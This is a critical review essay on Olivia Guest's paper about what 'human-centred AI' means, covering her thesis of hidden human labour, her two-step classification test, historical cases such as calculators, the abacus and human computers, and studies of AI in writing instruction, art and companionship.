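# Olivia Guest's "What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?"

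## What "human-centred AI" is said to mean, and Guest's objection

Researchers, companies and regulators use the label "human-centred AI" for artificial intelligence meant to serve people. Most of the literature has appeared since 2019, when Stanford University opened an institute under that name. Ryan (2024), in *We're only human after all*, counted 1,657 publications that mention the approach and at least 27 universities with a laboratory or centre devoted to it. IBM, Google and Microsoft have adopted the term, as have the European Union, the G7 and the OECD, an intergovernmental body that issues policy standards. The underlying ideas are older and come from human–computer interaction, the study of how people use computers, and from human-centred design, which starts from what users need.

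Olivia Guest, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University in the Netherlands, thinks the label gets the situation backwards. In *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?*, a preprint dated 26 July 2025, Guest (2025) argued that AI is inevitably human-centred, because people make it work and then disappear from view. The revised version, Guest (2026), appeared on 13 April 2026 in a special issue of *Behavioral Sciences* on human-centred AI. Guest kept the argument the same but added references, moved one key definition out of a footnote and sharpened some of the wording, changing "garment factory" to "sweatshop".

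### Four definitions and four themes

Andy Wills edited the special issue, and Guest starts from the editor's own words. Wills, in *Advanced Studies in Human-Centred AI*, the call for papers, wrote that the field "puts human behaviour and experience at the heart of artificial intelligence research". Guest sets three other definitions beside this one. Yvonne Rogers, who works on interaction design at University College London, gave the aim in 2022 as systems that enhance human capacities instead of replacing people through automation. IBM researchers wrote in the same year of systems that "amplify and augment rather than displace human abilities", and added human control, transparency, fair outcomes and privacy. An EU briefing of 2019 defined the human-centric approach as keeping human values central at every stage, from development to monitoring, on a foundation of fundamental rights and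 human dignity. (Ryan finds the same wording in the ethics guidelines of the EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI.)

From these definitions and the wider literature Guest draws four themes:

- supporting or enhancing people's skills, without displacing those skills or violating fundamental rights;
- building "human-aligned" values, such as explainability and transparency, into systems;
- taking human behaviour as a benchmark, so that "human-level" performance becomes the measure of a system;
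- studying the systems with the methods of psychology, as if they stood on an equal footing with people.

The list fairly describes how loosely people use the phrase, but its themes are not equally well supported. Rogers, IBM and the EU supply the first two. Of the four definitions, only the call for papers includes the benchmark and the psychological methods, and Guest quotes it selectively. Wills noted that people sometimes claim human-level performance for artificial neural networks (the layered statistical models behind most current AI), then asked how far the evidence supports the claim, but Guest's quotation ends before that question. Testing such a claim still requires a comparison with people, so the benchmark theme still applies, but as a research question rather than a goal.

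The themes also conflict. An engineer who tries to match people at a task is building something that could replace them, which the definitions from Rogers and IBM warn against. In *Toward human-centered AI-assisted terminology work*, San Martín (2025) defends the approach for people who compile specialist vocabularies and holds that AI should amplify human intelligence, not emulate it. Progress then depends on what people can do with a system, not on how closely it resembles them. Anyone who accepts that already has a reason to drop the benchmark, apart from Guest's argument.

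Applying psychological methods to neural networks conflicts less than it seems to with the EU's wording, in which human beings have a "unique and inalienable moral status". Psychologists have long run experiments on rats and pigeons without treating them as persons. Guest's complaint is more about evidence than morals. A researcher who runs psychological experiments on a neural network has already assumed that the network has a psychology, which is the point in dispute.

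Even the most widely supported theme, enhancing people without displacing them, has become harder to act on. In *Human-Centred AI or AI-Enabled HCI?*, a conference panel outline, Rogers, Churchill and colleagues (2026) still describe the aim as augmenting people, not replacing them. But they say the way forward became less clear after late 2022, once generative AI could perform all kinds of knowledge work. Their examples from their own profession are simulating users, running hypothetical experiments and analysing interviews.

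### The ghost in the machine

Rather than choosing among the definitions, Guest objects to their shared assumption that AI might or might not have people at its centre and that somebody has to put them there. According to Guest, AI always has people at its centre and "cannot be any other way". People enter every AI system as its users, as the inspiration for what it does, and as the human-in-the-loop, meaning a person whose work the system needs to function, whether or not the user can see it.

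Guest's argument relies most on the human-in-the-loop, whom Guest calls the ghost in the machine. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle used that phrase in 1949 to mock the idea of an immaterial mind steering a mechanical body. Guest reverses it, since the ghost is now often a living person. The main example is the Mechanical Turk, a chess-playing automaton that toured from the late 18th century to the mid-19th with a human player hidden in the cabinet. Amazon later took the name for a platform on which people do small tasks for pennies or dollars.

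Guest uses Karl Marx's idea of fetishism to explain why users overlook these people. In *Capital* (1867), Marx took the word from the study of religion, where a fetish is an object that people make and then credit with powers of its own. He thought that buyers and sellers treat goods in much the same way. A coat seems to have a price just as it has a weight, and the rate at which coats exchange for linen seems to belong to the goods. For Marx, the rate really reflects a relation among people, in this case how tailors and weavers divide up their labour.

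Guest applies to AI what the anthropologist Bryan Pfaffenberger wrote about technology in 1988, that relations among people produce it, yet it "appears before us in a fantastic form as relations among things". A chatbot's user sees a question and an answer, but not the people who wrote the training text, rated the draft answers and programmed the software, so the machine gets the credit for their work. Guest uses "de-fetishise" to mean making the people behind AI visible again.

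### The two-step test

To make the thesis usable, Guest redefines AI as a relationship between people and a device that appears to do some of their cognitive labour, meaning mental work such as calculating, remembering or writing. Guest compares the roles, real or perceived, that devices and people play, and does not claim that the two work alike inside.

At step 1 the analyst asks whether the device relates to cognitive labour. For a calculator, Guest answers yes, because without it somebody would have had to do the sum, and doing sums is mental work. Guest also lists words that often appear in such cases ("algorithm" and "automation" for the machine, "skill" and "thought" for the human), but warns that the words alone don't determine the answer.

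Almost everything passes. Guest calls this step "full-blown deflation" and welcomes the result because it gives AI a history that goes back to astrolabes and the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek geared model of the heavens. Guest excludes the saw because the carpenter's effort is plainly visible. That boundary is unclear, since sawing takes judgement, as Guest acknowledges, and a good saw guide reduces how much is needed.

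At step 2 the analyst asks *how* the device relates to cognitive labour. Guest distinguishes three types of relationship and describes each on eight rows. The preprint gives these typical values:

| a) Label | Replacement | Enhancement | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| b) Valence | neutral | beneficial | harmful |
| c) Effect on cognition | unaffected | reskilling | deskilling |
| d) Labour obfuscation | minimal | possible | maximal |
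| e) Human equivalence | worse or same | different | no |
| f) Human-in-the-loop | rare | possible | common |
| g) Human input | transparent | transparent | opaque |
| h) Desired output | specified | formal | unspecified |

The "valence" row gives Guest's verdict on the relationship. "Reskilling" means that people gain a skill by using the device, and "deskilling" means that they lose one or never acquire it. "Labour obfuscation" is how much the arrangement hides other people's work. "Human equivalence" compares the device with a person doing the same job. The last two rows cover how easily anyone can tell what the user put in, and how exactly anyone can state, and therefore check, what should come out.

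The types can overlap, and the values are only typical. The same device can also fall under different types depending on who uses it. A calculator displaces a skill when a child who has not yet learned to add relies on it, but it does no comparable harm to an adult who can already do arithmetic.

This flexibility means that a device falling under two types can be beneficial and harmful at once, and Guest gives no rule for weighing the benefit against the harm. Guest also gives none for cases where the rows conflict, such as when the hidden labour is maximal but the user's skill improves. Two careful analysts could fill in the columns differently and have no way to settle the difference. The test is useful as a checklist because it raises questions that a product team can easily skip (who else is working here? what will the user forget?), but it does not measure anything.

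The table also does not quite fit the thesis. Towards the end Guest insists that no machine free of a human-in-the-loop exists or ever will, yet in the replacement column the human-in-the-loop is "rare" and the hiding of labour "minimal". These claims are consistent only if the phrase has two senses, a wide one covering anyone who builds, operates or repairs the machine, and a narrow one covering workers other than the user who keep it running behind the scenes. The wide sense makes the thesis true of everything from clocks to chatbots, but the talk of ghosts and fetishes is persuasive because of the narrow sense, which applies mainly to the displacement column.

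### Depending on people and serving people

Once AI is defined as a relationship with people on one side, all AI involves people by definition, and no evidence about data workers is needed to show it. This would probably not trouble Guest, who cites the sociologist Nira Yuval-Davis for the view that definitions "have no inherent truth" and that people should judge them by their coherence and their fit with common sense and practice. But it does mean that IBM and the EU learn nothing new from "all AI is human-centred" unless Guest uses "human-centred" the way they do.

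Guest's argument, at least at first, runs roughly as follows. Advocates want AI with people at the centre, but all AI depends on human cognition, so people are already at the centre and could not be anywhere else. This follows if being "at the centre" means being indispensable, but the advocates mean something closer to being the one whose interests count. A Victorian coal mine depended on its miners, but we would not call it miner-centred. Guest's own table shows the same difference, since the human-in-the-loop is most common in the column marked harmful.

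The paper contains an answer to this, although Guest does not present it as one. The final section describes what it would take "to truly centre the human in AI", and the first requirement is to admit that the human is already central. Guest therefore distinguishes the human's centrality, which is a fact about how AI works, from centring the human, which people have to bring about and, on Guest's account, mostly have not. On this reading, Guest argues that a field must notice people's presence before it can look after them, and the argument no longer slides from one meaning to the other. Guest's demands on the field follow from that precondition.

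This is the better argument, but Guest can't make it and keep the slogan. If truly centring people is an achievement that much current AI falls short of, then AI *can* be some other way, and a label for AI that does centre people is useful. Guest can still object to whom the advocates have in mind. In the definitions from Rogers and IBM, "the human" is most naturally the person using the system, not the person who labels its training data. The objection looks right to me for those definitions, but it goes too far as a criticism of the whole field, because San Martín counts poor working conditions in data annotation, and other invisible work behind AI, among the ethical concerns of human-centred AI.

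### Other critics, and the case for the term

Ryan had reached a similar conclusion a year before the preprint, through a different argument. Ryan read 20 texts on human-centred AI using Michel Foucault's *The Order of Things*, a history of how European thought came to make "man" an object of knowledge, and rejected the claim that people are not yet at the centre. Ryan argued that people already develop AI for people, and that much of it sorts and classifies them. Ryan also argued that advocates of human-centred AI have set up a straw man, because nobody describes their own work as "machine-centred". For Guest, the overlooked human is the worker behind the system, while for Ryan it is the person the system categorises.

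Ryan therefore doubts that more centring would help, and objects that a concern for humans alone leaves out other species and the planet. Ryan also suspects "human-washing", in which a company endorses the phrase but commits to very little. In the trade press, CXM's *Is Human-Centric AI Just Marketing Spin?* similarly raises the possibility that businesses are giving familiar automation strategies a new name.

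Other critics question how the field understands the word "human". Braun and Meacham (2024), in *A Plea for (In)Human-centred AI*, use the French philosopher Jean-François Lyotard's idea of the "inhuman" to argue for a broader picture of the person that includes vulnerability and novelty. They want to enrich human-centred AI rather than abandon it. *Making sense of the human in human-centered AI*, which draws on Hannah Arendt, identifies five traits in the literature's picture of the human: universalism, individualism, instrumentalism, psychologism and exceptionalism. Kubes (2025) calls for a feminist framework for AI. The criticism of individualism is closest to Guest's, since a designer who pictures a lone user is unlikely to think of the many people behind the system. But Guest redefines "AI" and mostly leaves "human" as it is.

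No scholar appears to have published a reply to Guest's paper as of December 2026. The response so far has come from sympathisers like Gaskell (2026), whose blog summary of the preprint ends by urging readers to stop treating the human as a ghost.

The best case for the term predates Guest's paper. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, attacked the assumption that more automation means less human control. Engineers had inherited it from a ten-level scale published in 1978, on which the person makes every decision at the bottom, and the computer decides everything and ignores the person at the top. Ryan's straw man therefore has at least a published scale behind it. Shneiderman made automation and control two separate axes and argued that designers should often aim high on both.

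Pain relief after surgery shows the difference. A plain morphine drip, low in both automation and human control, delivers a fixed amount. A more automated machine sets the dose using the time of day and body sensors, but sensors cannot measure how much pain the patient feels. With a hand-held trigger, the patient decides, within limits that prevent an overdose. Shneiderman prefers a design that keeps the trigger, uses machine learning to adjust the doses, gives patients the reasons for the limits, and has hospital staff monitor hundreds of devices from a control centre. Those staff are humans-in-the-loop in Guest's sense, and the design openly depends on them.

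Shneiderman's framework can also be used to identify failures, such as MCAS, the automatic flight-control system on the Boeing 737 MAX. MCAS relied on a single sensor, the user manual did not describe it, and pilots were not trained to override it. It depended on human designers and pilots as much as any other cockpit system did, so it was equally human-centred in Guest's first sense. It was not human-centred in Shneiderman's sense. His use of the term is useful because it distinguishes MCAS from a phone camera, which focuses by itself and leaves the framing to the user.

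Shneiderman's axes leave out most of what Guest cares about. They describe the situation of the person operating the system. A system could score high on both axes while depending on the hidden work of low-paid annotators and causing its users to forget how to do the job themselves. Shneiderman acknowledges deskilling, listing it among the difficult questions that remain, and *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026), a recent overview that restates the framework, tells designers to consider where human learning matters most. The chart reserves a region of low automation for activities like piano playing and baking, which people want to master for their own sake, but has no such region for skills that people gladly hand over and then need when the machine fails.

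## Six older technologies put to the test

Before applying the two-step test to chatbots, Guest tries it on six older technologies. Three of them calculate (the abacus, the calculator and the digital computer) and three do not (the alarm clock, the camera and the garment factory). Guest pairs each one with a human ability or trade and fills in the eight rows. The choice of ability or trade affects the verdict a good deal.

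### The calculator

Someone who adds two numbers on a calculator leaves only the adding to the machine and still has to know which numbers to enter, which operation to choose and which buttons to press. The child in Guest's example recognises digits and the plus sign but has not learned to add. The child's entries below summarise Guest's discussion (the last three are remarks about calculators in general), and the adult's come from the preprint's table.

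| | Child who cannot yet add | Adult who can |
|---|---|---|
| a) Label | mostly displacement | replacement |
| b) Valence | harmful | neutral |
| c) Effect on cognition | does not learn addition | unaffected |
| d) Labour obfuscation | likely | moderate |
| e) Human equivalence | no | better |
| f) Human-in-the-loop | absent or minimal | none |
| g) Human input | easy to identify | function, numbers |
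| h) Desired output | well specified, checkable | result of calculation |

The child's case depends mainly on row c. Learning to add means memorising the sums of small numbers and then the rules for larger ones, and a child with a calculator can skip both. When a sum is too large for the calculator, an adult can break it into parts or finish on paper, but the child needs somebody who can add. Guest presumably expects the calculator to hide that person's work.

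Rows f to h count against calling this displacement. Displacement typically involves people working behind the device, input that is hard to trace and output that nobody has specified, and a calculator has none of these. Guest gives the effect on the child more weight than all three, which seems reasonable. Row h also depends on the user, because anyone who can add can check the answer, but this child can't.

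Guest classifies the adult's relationship with the technology in two different ways. The preprint's table lists it as replacement, which fits a later passage where Guest describes it as "overall neutral" and offering no new skills. But when introducing the test, Guest calls the same relationship "likely enhancement", because adults keep their mathematical skills and get answers faster. Guest kept both passages in the journal version.

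The two answers reflect two meanings of "enhancement". An adult with a calculator can do more than an adult without one, which is roughly what IBM's researchers meant by amplifying human abilities. But once the calculator is taken away, the adult is no better at arithmetic than before. This second standard is stricter and more useful, since almost any device that saves time passes the first. Even by the second standard, "unaffected" may be too favourable. Guest concedes in a footnote that skills like long division perhaps "atrophy, but we tolerate this". If they do, the calculator deskills adults a little, and "unaffected" means only that people accept the loss.

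Guest's main evidence that calculators harm children is that schools keep calculators away from them. England's 2013 national curriculum does delay calculators until near the end of primary school, and then only for pupils whose written and mental arithmetic is secure. But a rule like this doesn't show that its makers' beliefs were right.

The research is more favourable to calculators. Hembree and Dessart (1986), in *Effects of Hand-Held Calculators in Precollege Mathematics Education*, combined 79 research reports and found that pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary lessons generally improved at pencil-and-paper arithmetic. The exception was the fourth grade (ages nine to ten), where sustained use seemed to hold average pupils back. Ellington (2003), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Calculators on Students' Achievement and Attitude Levels*, pooled 54 studies and found that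 pupils who had used calculators in class did better on tests that allowed them. Results on tests without calculators were mixed, but Ellington found no sign that calculators had hindered the pupils' skills.

None of this refutes Guest's example, because the pupils in these studies mostly used calculators while also learning arithmetic, whereas Guest's child uses one instead of learning it. The harm comes from skipping the lessons, and a school can prevent that without banning calculators.

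### The abacus and the digital computer

For the other five technologies, the preprint's table has these entries:

| Device, and what Guest compares it with | Label | Effect on cognition | Labour obfuscation | Human equivalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abacus / mental arithmetic | enhancement | reskilling | none | same |
| Digital computer / human computer | displacement | deskilling | high | quantity, not quality |
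| Alarm clock / knocker-upper | replacement | reskilling | minimal | worse or same |
| Camera / human vision | enhancement | unaffected | moderate | different or better |
| Garment factory / seamstress or tailor | displacement | deskilling | maximal | quantity, not quality |

An abacus is useless to anyone who does not know how to move the beads, so Guest lists "full-blown cognition" under "human input". Practised users can eventually do without the device by picturing the beads and moving them in their heads, a technique called mental abacus. This meets the stricter standard for enhancement because the skill remains when the device is gone.

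Guest reports "a marked benefit to mental arithmetic" from the abacus and cites four publications, but at least two of them give limited support. Lima-Silva, Barbosa and colleagues (2021), in *Cognitive training using the abacus*, reviewed the literature and included only eight studies, six of them on children. Xie, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Long-term abacus training gains in children are predicted by medial temporal lobe*, studied which brain features predict how much a child gains, not whether an abacus works better than other lessons.

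A stronger test comes from a charitable school for low-income families in Vadodara, India. For *Learning Mathematics in a Visuospatial Format* (2016), Barner, Alvarez and colleagues randomly assigned 204 children aged five to seven to three extra hours a week of either abacus training or ordinary mathematics, for three years. Both groups had the same amount of extra teaching, so teaching time alone could not explain a difference between them. At the end the abacus group was ahead in arithmetic by 0.60 standard deviations, enough for its average pupil to outscore roughly 73 per cent of the other group. The gaps on three other mathematics tests were smaller, from 0.13 to 0.28.

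Children who began with a better memory for the positions of objects gained most from abacus training, while those with a weaker one did about as well as the comparison group. Despite randomisation, the abacus group was already ahead on two of the four mathematics tests before training began. Barner and colleagues adjusted for this in their analysis, but advised caution about the size of the gains until somebody repeated the trial.

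Shorter training looks less promising. After a year of abacus lessons at a public school in the north-eastern United States, first- and second-graders had improved no more in arithmetic than schoolmates who followed only the usual curriculum. At the end of that year, about a fifth of the first-graders could accurately read a multi-digit number off an abacus.

Some researchers make the broader claim that the abacus trains the mind in general. In *Abacus Training Affects Math and Task Switching Abilities and Modulates Their Relationships*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2015) randomly assigned 70 seven-year-olds to either two hours of abacus training a week or none, and tested them after one year and after three. The trained children were better at mathematics, but the gap between the groups on the cognitive tasks did not widen with further training. If the training had caused that gap, it should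 have widened. In Vadodara, Barner and colleagues found no lasting improvement in spatial memory or reasoning. *Abacus training is linked to better math and memory skills* (Petrova, 2026) reports on a study in which abacus pupils did better on mathematics tests, partly because of stronger number processing and attention. That is an association, and keener pupils may be more likely to take up the abacus. Guest's "reskilling" therefore holds for arithmetic, at least for some children after several years, and does not depend on the broader claim.

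The digital computer is a harder case, because people who did calculations for a living were once also called computers. In the 20th century, many of them were women. One of Guest's examples is Katherine Johnson, who calculated spacecraft trajectories at NASA. She worked backwards from where a capsule should land to when it should take off. When NASA moved the work to electronic machines, engineers asked her to check the machine's trajectory, which proved correct.

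The British example is the Women's Royal Naval Service, whose members worked on the codebreaking machines Tunny and Colossus during the Second World War. New arrivals trained for two weeks in binary mathematics, the teleprinter alphabet, reading punched tape by eye and how the machines worked. Guest quotes the historian Mar Hicks, who argues in *Programmed Inequality* (2017) that the work was skilled and that people later took it for drudgery because women did it.

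Guest sees a wider pattern in these cases and calls it "Pygmalion displacement", a term from a 2023 paper with Lelia Erscoi and Annelies Kleinherenbrink. In Ovid's story, Pygmalion shuns real women and falls in love with a statue he has carved. Guest defines the term as a process in which machines or algorithms displace women, dehumanising the women and humanising the technology. The word "computer", for example, first referred to a person and later to the machine, and people soon began to call the machines "electronic brains" while forgetting the women.

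The entry "quantity, not quality" reflects another argument from that paper. Promoters said that electronic computers were faster than human ones and made fewer errors. Guest objects that the two were never equivalent, since a woman who calculates the path of a shell can also ask whether anyone should fire it. Guest gives no example of a human computer who did so, but it is fair to say that the job left room for the question, though an employer might not have counted it as part of the work.

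Guest's examples are better evidence of erasure than of deskilling. The naval staff were needed to run Colossus and learned new skills from the work. Johnson lost no ability when the machines arrived, and for a time the engineers trusted her arithmetic more than the machines'. Dorothy Vaughan, shown with two colleagues in the photograph Guest prints in this column, went on to learn the programming language FORTRAN and teach it to others. The *occupation* of human computer did disappear, and the skill largely went with it. In Britain, though, according to Hicks, government and industry pushed the women out of computing after the war as the work gained status, and recruited men instead. That is a serious harm, but a table about a device and its users has no obvious place for the employer's role in it.

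### The alarm clock, the camera and the garment factory

Knocker-uppers were paid to get people out of bed in time for work. A photograph from 1931 shows one of them, Mary Smith, waking dockers in Limehouse, east London, with a peashooter. An alarm clock does nearly all of this job but, as Guest notes, cannot make sure that anyone gets up. People sleep through alarms, and parents still wake their children for school. Guest therefore rates the alarm clock "worse or same" under human equivalence. Guest extends the point to phone reminders, which can tell someone to take out the rubbish but cannot take it out for them.

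Guest rates the alarm clock neutral, yet in the same passage calls clocks "hegemonic tools, backbones of industrialism and capitalism" and quotes the anarchist writer George Woodcock, who complained in 1944 that clocks had come to dominate people's lives. These judgements are compatible if the first concerns a person's abilities and the second concerns power. The dockers, for example, needed Mary Smith because their employers ran the docks by the clock. But the eight rows cover skill, hidden work, input and output, not what a device lets other people demand of its user, so a technology could score "neutral" while reorganising everyone's day.

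With the camera, Guest moves from a trade to a human ability, vision. Guest counts the camera as enhancement because taking photographs does not make anybody see worse and the pictures help people remember the past. The first claim is hard to dispute. The second is true of people who look at their pictures, but psychologists have also studied how taking them affects memory.

Henkel (2014), in *Point-and-Shoot Memories*, asked people on a tour of an art museum to photograph some objects and only look at others. They later remembered fewer of the objects they had photographed, and fewer details of them. Zooming in on part of an object removed the disadvantage, which suggests that the cause was inattention rather than the camera itself. Barasch and colleagues (2017), in *Photographic Memory*, found that people who could choose what to photograph recognised more of what they had seen than people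 without cameras, even if they didn't look at their pictures again, but remembered less of what they had heard. So photography can strengthen or weaken unaided memory, depending on where it directs attention. "Unaffected" is right for eyesight but too simple for memory, the ability that Guest's case for enhancement relies on.

The camera's label depends on what it is compared with. Painters of miniature portraits lost most of their trade to photographers in the mid-19th century. If Guest had compared the camera with these painters, as the garment factory is compared with the tailor, the natural label would have been "displacement".

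The garment factory is the most clearly harmful of the six. According to Guest, skilled adults once made people a few well-fitting clothes that could last a lifetime. Now people buy many cheap clothes, often made by workers in harmful conditions, some of them underage, and no longer bother to alter them. Guest compares this to the Mechanical Turk because the buyer sees the product but not the workers inside the factory.

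This account makes the past look better than it was. Many poorer people wore second-hand or home-made clothes, and tailoring had its own sweatshops, which Charles Kingsley attacked in his 1850 pamphlet *Cheap Clothes and Nasty*. The case also fits the definition of AI only loosely, because a garment factory does not appear to think or sew by itself, and most buyers know, if they think about it, that people made the shirt. It works best as an analogy for hidden labour, rather than as a finding. Guest's change of name to "sweatshop" in the journal makes the harm part of the description, so the rows add little to the judgement.

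### Whose skill counts

Two entries in the preprint's table are exceptions to its usual pattern. Replacement typically leaves cognition unaffected and enhancement typically brings reskilling, but the alarm clock, a replacement, has "reskilling" and the camera, an enhancement, has "unaffected". Guest defends the camera's entry in the text, so the two were not simply swapped by mistake. Guest never names the skill that alarm clock users gain, though the nearest candidate is perhaps learning to run one's day with reminders.

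Guest can reply that a device may depart from the typical values on a row or two and keep its label, much as a patient can have measles without every symptom. This is a legitimate way to define a category, but it weakens the link between the rows and the verdict. The camera and the adult's calculator have the same entries for effect on cognition ("unaffected") and labour obfuscation ("moderate"), yet Guest rates the camera beneficial and the calculator neutral. Both give their users something useful, whether a lasting picture or a fast and correct sum. Something other than those two rows must explain the different ratings, and Guest does not say what it is.

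The lost trades are a bigger problem. Knocker-uppers and human computers both did paid work that a machine took over. Guest rates the first change neutral and the second harmful, apparently because the table considers the sleeper's skills for the alarm clock but the displaced worker's for the digital computer. The alarm clock would look worse if it were judged by its effect on knocker-uppers, and the digital computer would look much better if it were judged by its effect on users. An engineer who used to send sums to Johnson's office could now get far more of them done. Guest comes close to this distinction when discussing thermostats, which cause "no deskilling on an individual level" because people can still feel whether a room is cold, but the table has no row for the level at which deskilling occurs.

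There are some good reasons to treat the alarm clock and the digital computer differently. A digital computer runs on the work of programmers whom its users rarely think about, whereas nobody works out of sight to make an alarm clock ring. People also didn't credit alarm clocks with minds, so the humanising half of Pygmalion displacement is missing. But these reasons concern who gets credit for the work, and they do not show that a knocker-upper's livelihood mattered less than a human computer's.

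Guest's treatment of the calculator suggests a fix, because it classifies the device separately for the child and the adult. An analyst could do the same for everyone a device affects, including people who never use it. The alarm clock would then count as replacement in the docker's case and displacement in Mary Smith's. The digital computer would count as enhancement for Vaughan, who learned to program it, and as displacement for any colleague who lost a job to it and didn't get that training.

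## Writing tools, image generators and companion chatbots

Guest classifies the calculator differently for a child and an adult, but gives the newest technologies the same label whoever uses them. These are the large language model or LLM (a system trained on large amounts of text to produce text), the image generator and the chatbot, which Guest compares with essay writing, the artist and human companionship respectively. Guest classifies all three as displacement and rates them as harmful, deskilling and worse than the human, with maximal hidden labour. The preprint's table also lists the same human-in-the-loop ("data, programmers, sweatshop workers") and input ("so-called prompts") for all three. Only the desired output differs, being an essay or image that matches the prompt or, for companionship, "unclear, wellness".

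Guest argues that chatbot users, unlike a carpenter with a saw, "contribute nothing other than input" and so harm their chance of learning anything substantial. Guest also denies that prompt engineering, or wording requests to a model, is a skill, and asks what voice people have left if their essays and pictures are copied from a machine that performs "patchwork plagiarism". These claims are largely about what happens to users, so experiments can test them.

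### Learning to write

As evidence of harm to learning, Guest cites Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. Nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey practised mathematics with one of two chatbots or with only their textbook and notes. GPT Base worked like ordinary ChatGPT. GPT Tutor included input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails Generative AI Can Harm Education*. During practice, the Base group did 48 per cent better than the students without AI, and the Tutor group did 127 per cent better. In a later exam without chatbots, the Base group did 17 per cent worse than the students who had practised without AI, while the Tutor group did about the same as them.

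The Base result supports Guest, but the Tutor result makes a single label for both chatbots hard to defend. Both gave access to GPT-4, but only Base did clear damage. Tutor still does not meet the standard for enhancement that the abacus met, because its users' large advantage disappeared when they lost access to it, leaving them with no extra skill.

The experiment also tested mathematics, not essays, and trials of AI in writing have had better results. In *Coach not crutch* (Lira, Rogers and colleagues, 2025), 2,238 people took a short lesson in five principles of professional writing. Some then practised rewriting a cover letter with an AI tool, while others practised without it or did not practise. Everyone then rewrote a new letter without AI. Those who had practised with the tool typed much less during practice, yet their final letters were 0.38 standard deviations better than those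 of people who had practised alone, and the gap was as large a day later. In a further experiment, people who only looked at a letter revised by the tool improved as much as those who practised with it, which suggests that they were learning from a good example.

The tool revised letters according to the same five principles that the raters used to score them, so the gain partly shows that people can learn those principles. When other raters chose which applicant to interview, the advantage over solo practice was small (54 per cent against 50). Rewriting a bad letter also spares the writer the hardest part of an essay, which is finding something to say.

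Contractor and Reyes (2026) come closer to Guest's example in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture, and write an essay of about 500 words on it. Half the laboratories allowed AI and half forbade it. Students with access to AI scored higher on tests taken without it, by 0.28 standard deviations straight afterwards and 0.21 a week later.

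Using the ChatGPT logs, Contractor and Reyes classified 61 per cent of the AI users as working with the tool, mostly by asking it to explain things, and 9 per cent as having it do the work. Most of the rest did both. The students who delegated handed in better essays than those without AI, but they had lost that advantage a week later, when they wrote alone. Guest would predict this result, but the evidence is weak because 9 per cent of the users in a trial this size is only a few people, and they chose how to use the tool.

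*The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), a review from Stanford's AI Hub for Education, finds the same division in a wider literature. Of 1,686 papers, Walker, Fesler and colleagues selected 52 with strong causal evidence. AI seemed more likely to help when students used it to understand new material than when they had it produce their work, although neither use helped consistently. The reviewers are more cautious than Contractor and Reyes about the later essays, listing gains in style, clarity and relevance but none in overall quality.

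Schwartz (2026) reported the review in *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* for Education Week. Some larger syntheses are more positive, but a separate review judged them fatally flawed, according to Sawchuk (2026) in *The Research on AI in Education Is a Mess*. Nobody yet knows whether the gains last for years, or whether the losses do, as the word "deskilling" would ordinarily imply.

### Artists

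The evidence on image generators covers output and income better than skill. Zhou and Lee (2024), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Human Creativity, and Art*, studied more than four million works by over 50,000 users of an online art platform. Artists who adopted image generators became about 25 per cent more productive, and viewers became more likely to mark their work as a favourite. The subject matter of the average work became less novel. These findings don't show whether the artists could still draw as well as before.

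*From Producing to Validating* (2026) summarises research on freelancers in which demand fell most for coding, content writing and image generation, and those in the more exposed occupations lost both contracts and earnings. High ratings gave no protection, and the best-rated freelancers may even have lost the most. The paper also argues that deskilling follows, because people struggling to stay employable learn whatever currently sells and give up on deeper skills. This route from lost income to lost skill is plausible and fits Guest's label well, but so far it is only an argument about a risk.

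*Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art* (2025) followed a group of Chinese digital painters over several years. Many first saw AI as a threat, then came to use it for ideas and rough material, and later grew more ambivalent. One said in 2025, "I have no meaning anymore". That painter had lost a reason to use their ability, though not necessarily the ability itself, and none of Guest's eight rows covers that kind of loss.

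Other artists use AI for a small part of the job. In *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (2025), one creative worker praised a Spider-Verse film for using what seemed to be generative AI to keep the hand-drawn lines consistent from frame to frame. Workers in the study also feared that generators would leave people with a shallower understanding of the creative process. Guest compares the generator with the artist, which fits the case of a client who uses one instead of commissioning illustrations. But an animator who uses AI to correct lines is still drawing, so it is fairer to compare the AI with the chore it replaces.

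### Companionship and the video-game dilemma

Guest says that chatbots do immense psychological damage to certain users and that "even the companies involved accept this potential harm". She cites Phang and colleagues (2025), *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, a study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. It included a trial in which nearly 1,000 people used ChatGPT daily for four weeks. Those who used it most tended to be lonelier, to depend on it more and to spend less time with other people. But the researchers randomised the kind of chatbot and conversation, not the amount of use, so it may be that lonely people talk to chatbots more. The trial also had no comparison group without a chatbot.

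Other trials have found benefits, at least for a while. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas and colleagues (2025) found that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a person, and more than watching videos. Walker and colleagues describe two trials with college students. In the first, 134 students spent two weeks either discussing their social dilemmas with an AI companion or keeping a journal, and all three styles of companion raised their confidence in dealing with people. In the second, using a well-being app for six weeks improved resilience and social connection but had no significant effect on depression, anxiety or stress.

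A larger trial is less encouraging. Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Steering Vectors Reveal Dose and Exposure-Dependent Impacts of Human-AI Relationships*, varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its users. After a month, people showed signs of attachment but no discernible improvement in their psychological or social health. Chatbots can evidently give momentary relief while users grow more dependent on them. Calling them "harmful" to every user is therefore too strong, but the worry is reasonable. AI researchers have paid it little attention. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, searched the titles and abstracts of about 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025 and found ten on threats to users' cognition or mental health.

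Guest also offers an argument that does not depend on trials. Defenders of violent video games used to say that the violence did not carry over into real life, because players know the characters are not people. Guest reasons that if this logic holds, lonely users will gain little or nothing from a chatbot they know is not a person. If it does not, and users believe the chatbot has a mind, then "much more has unravelled".

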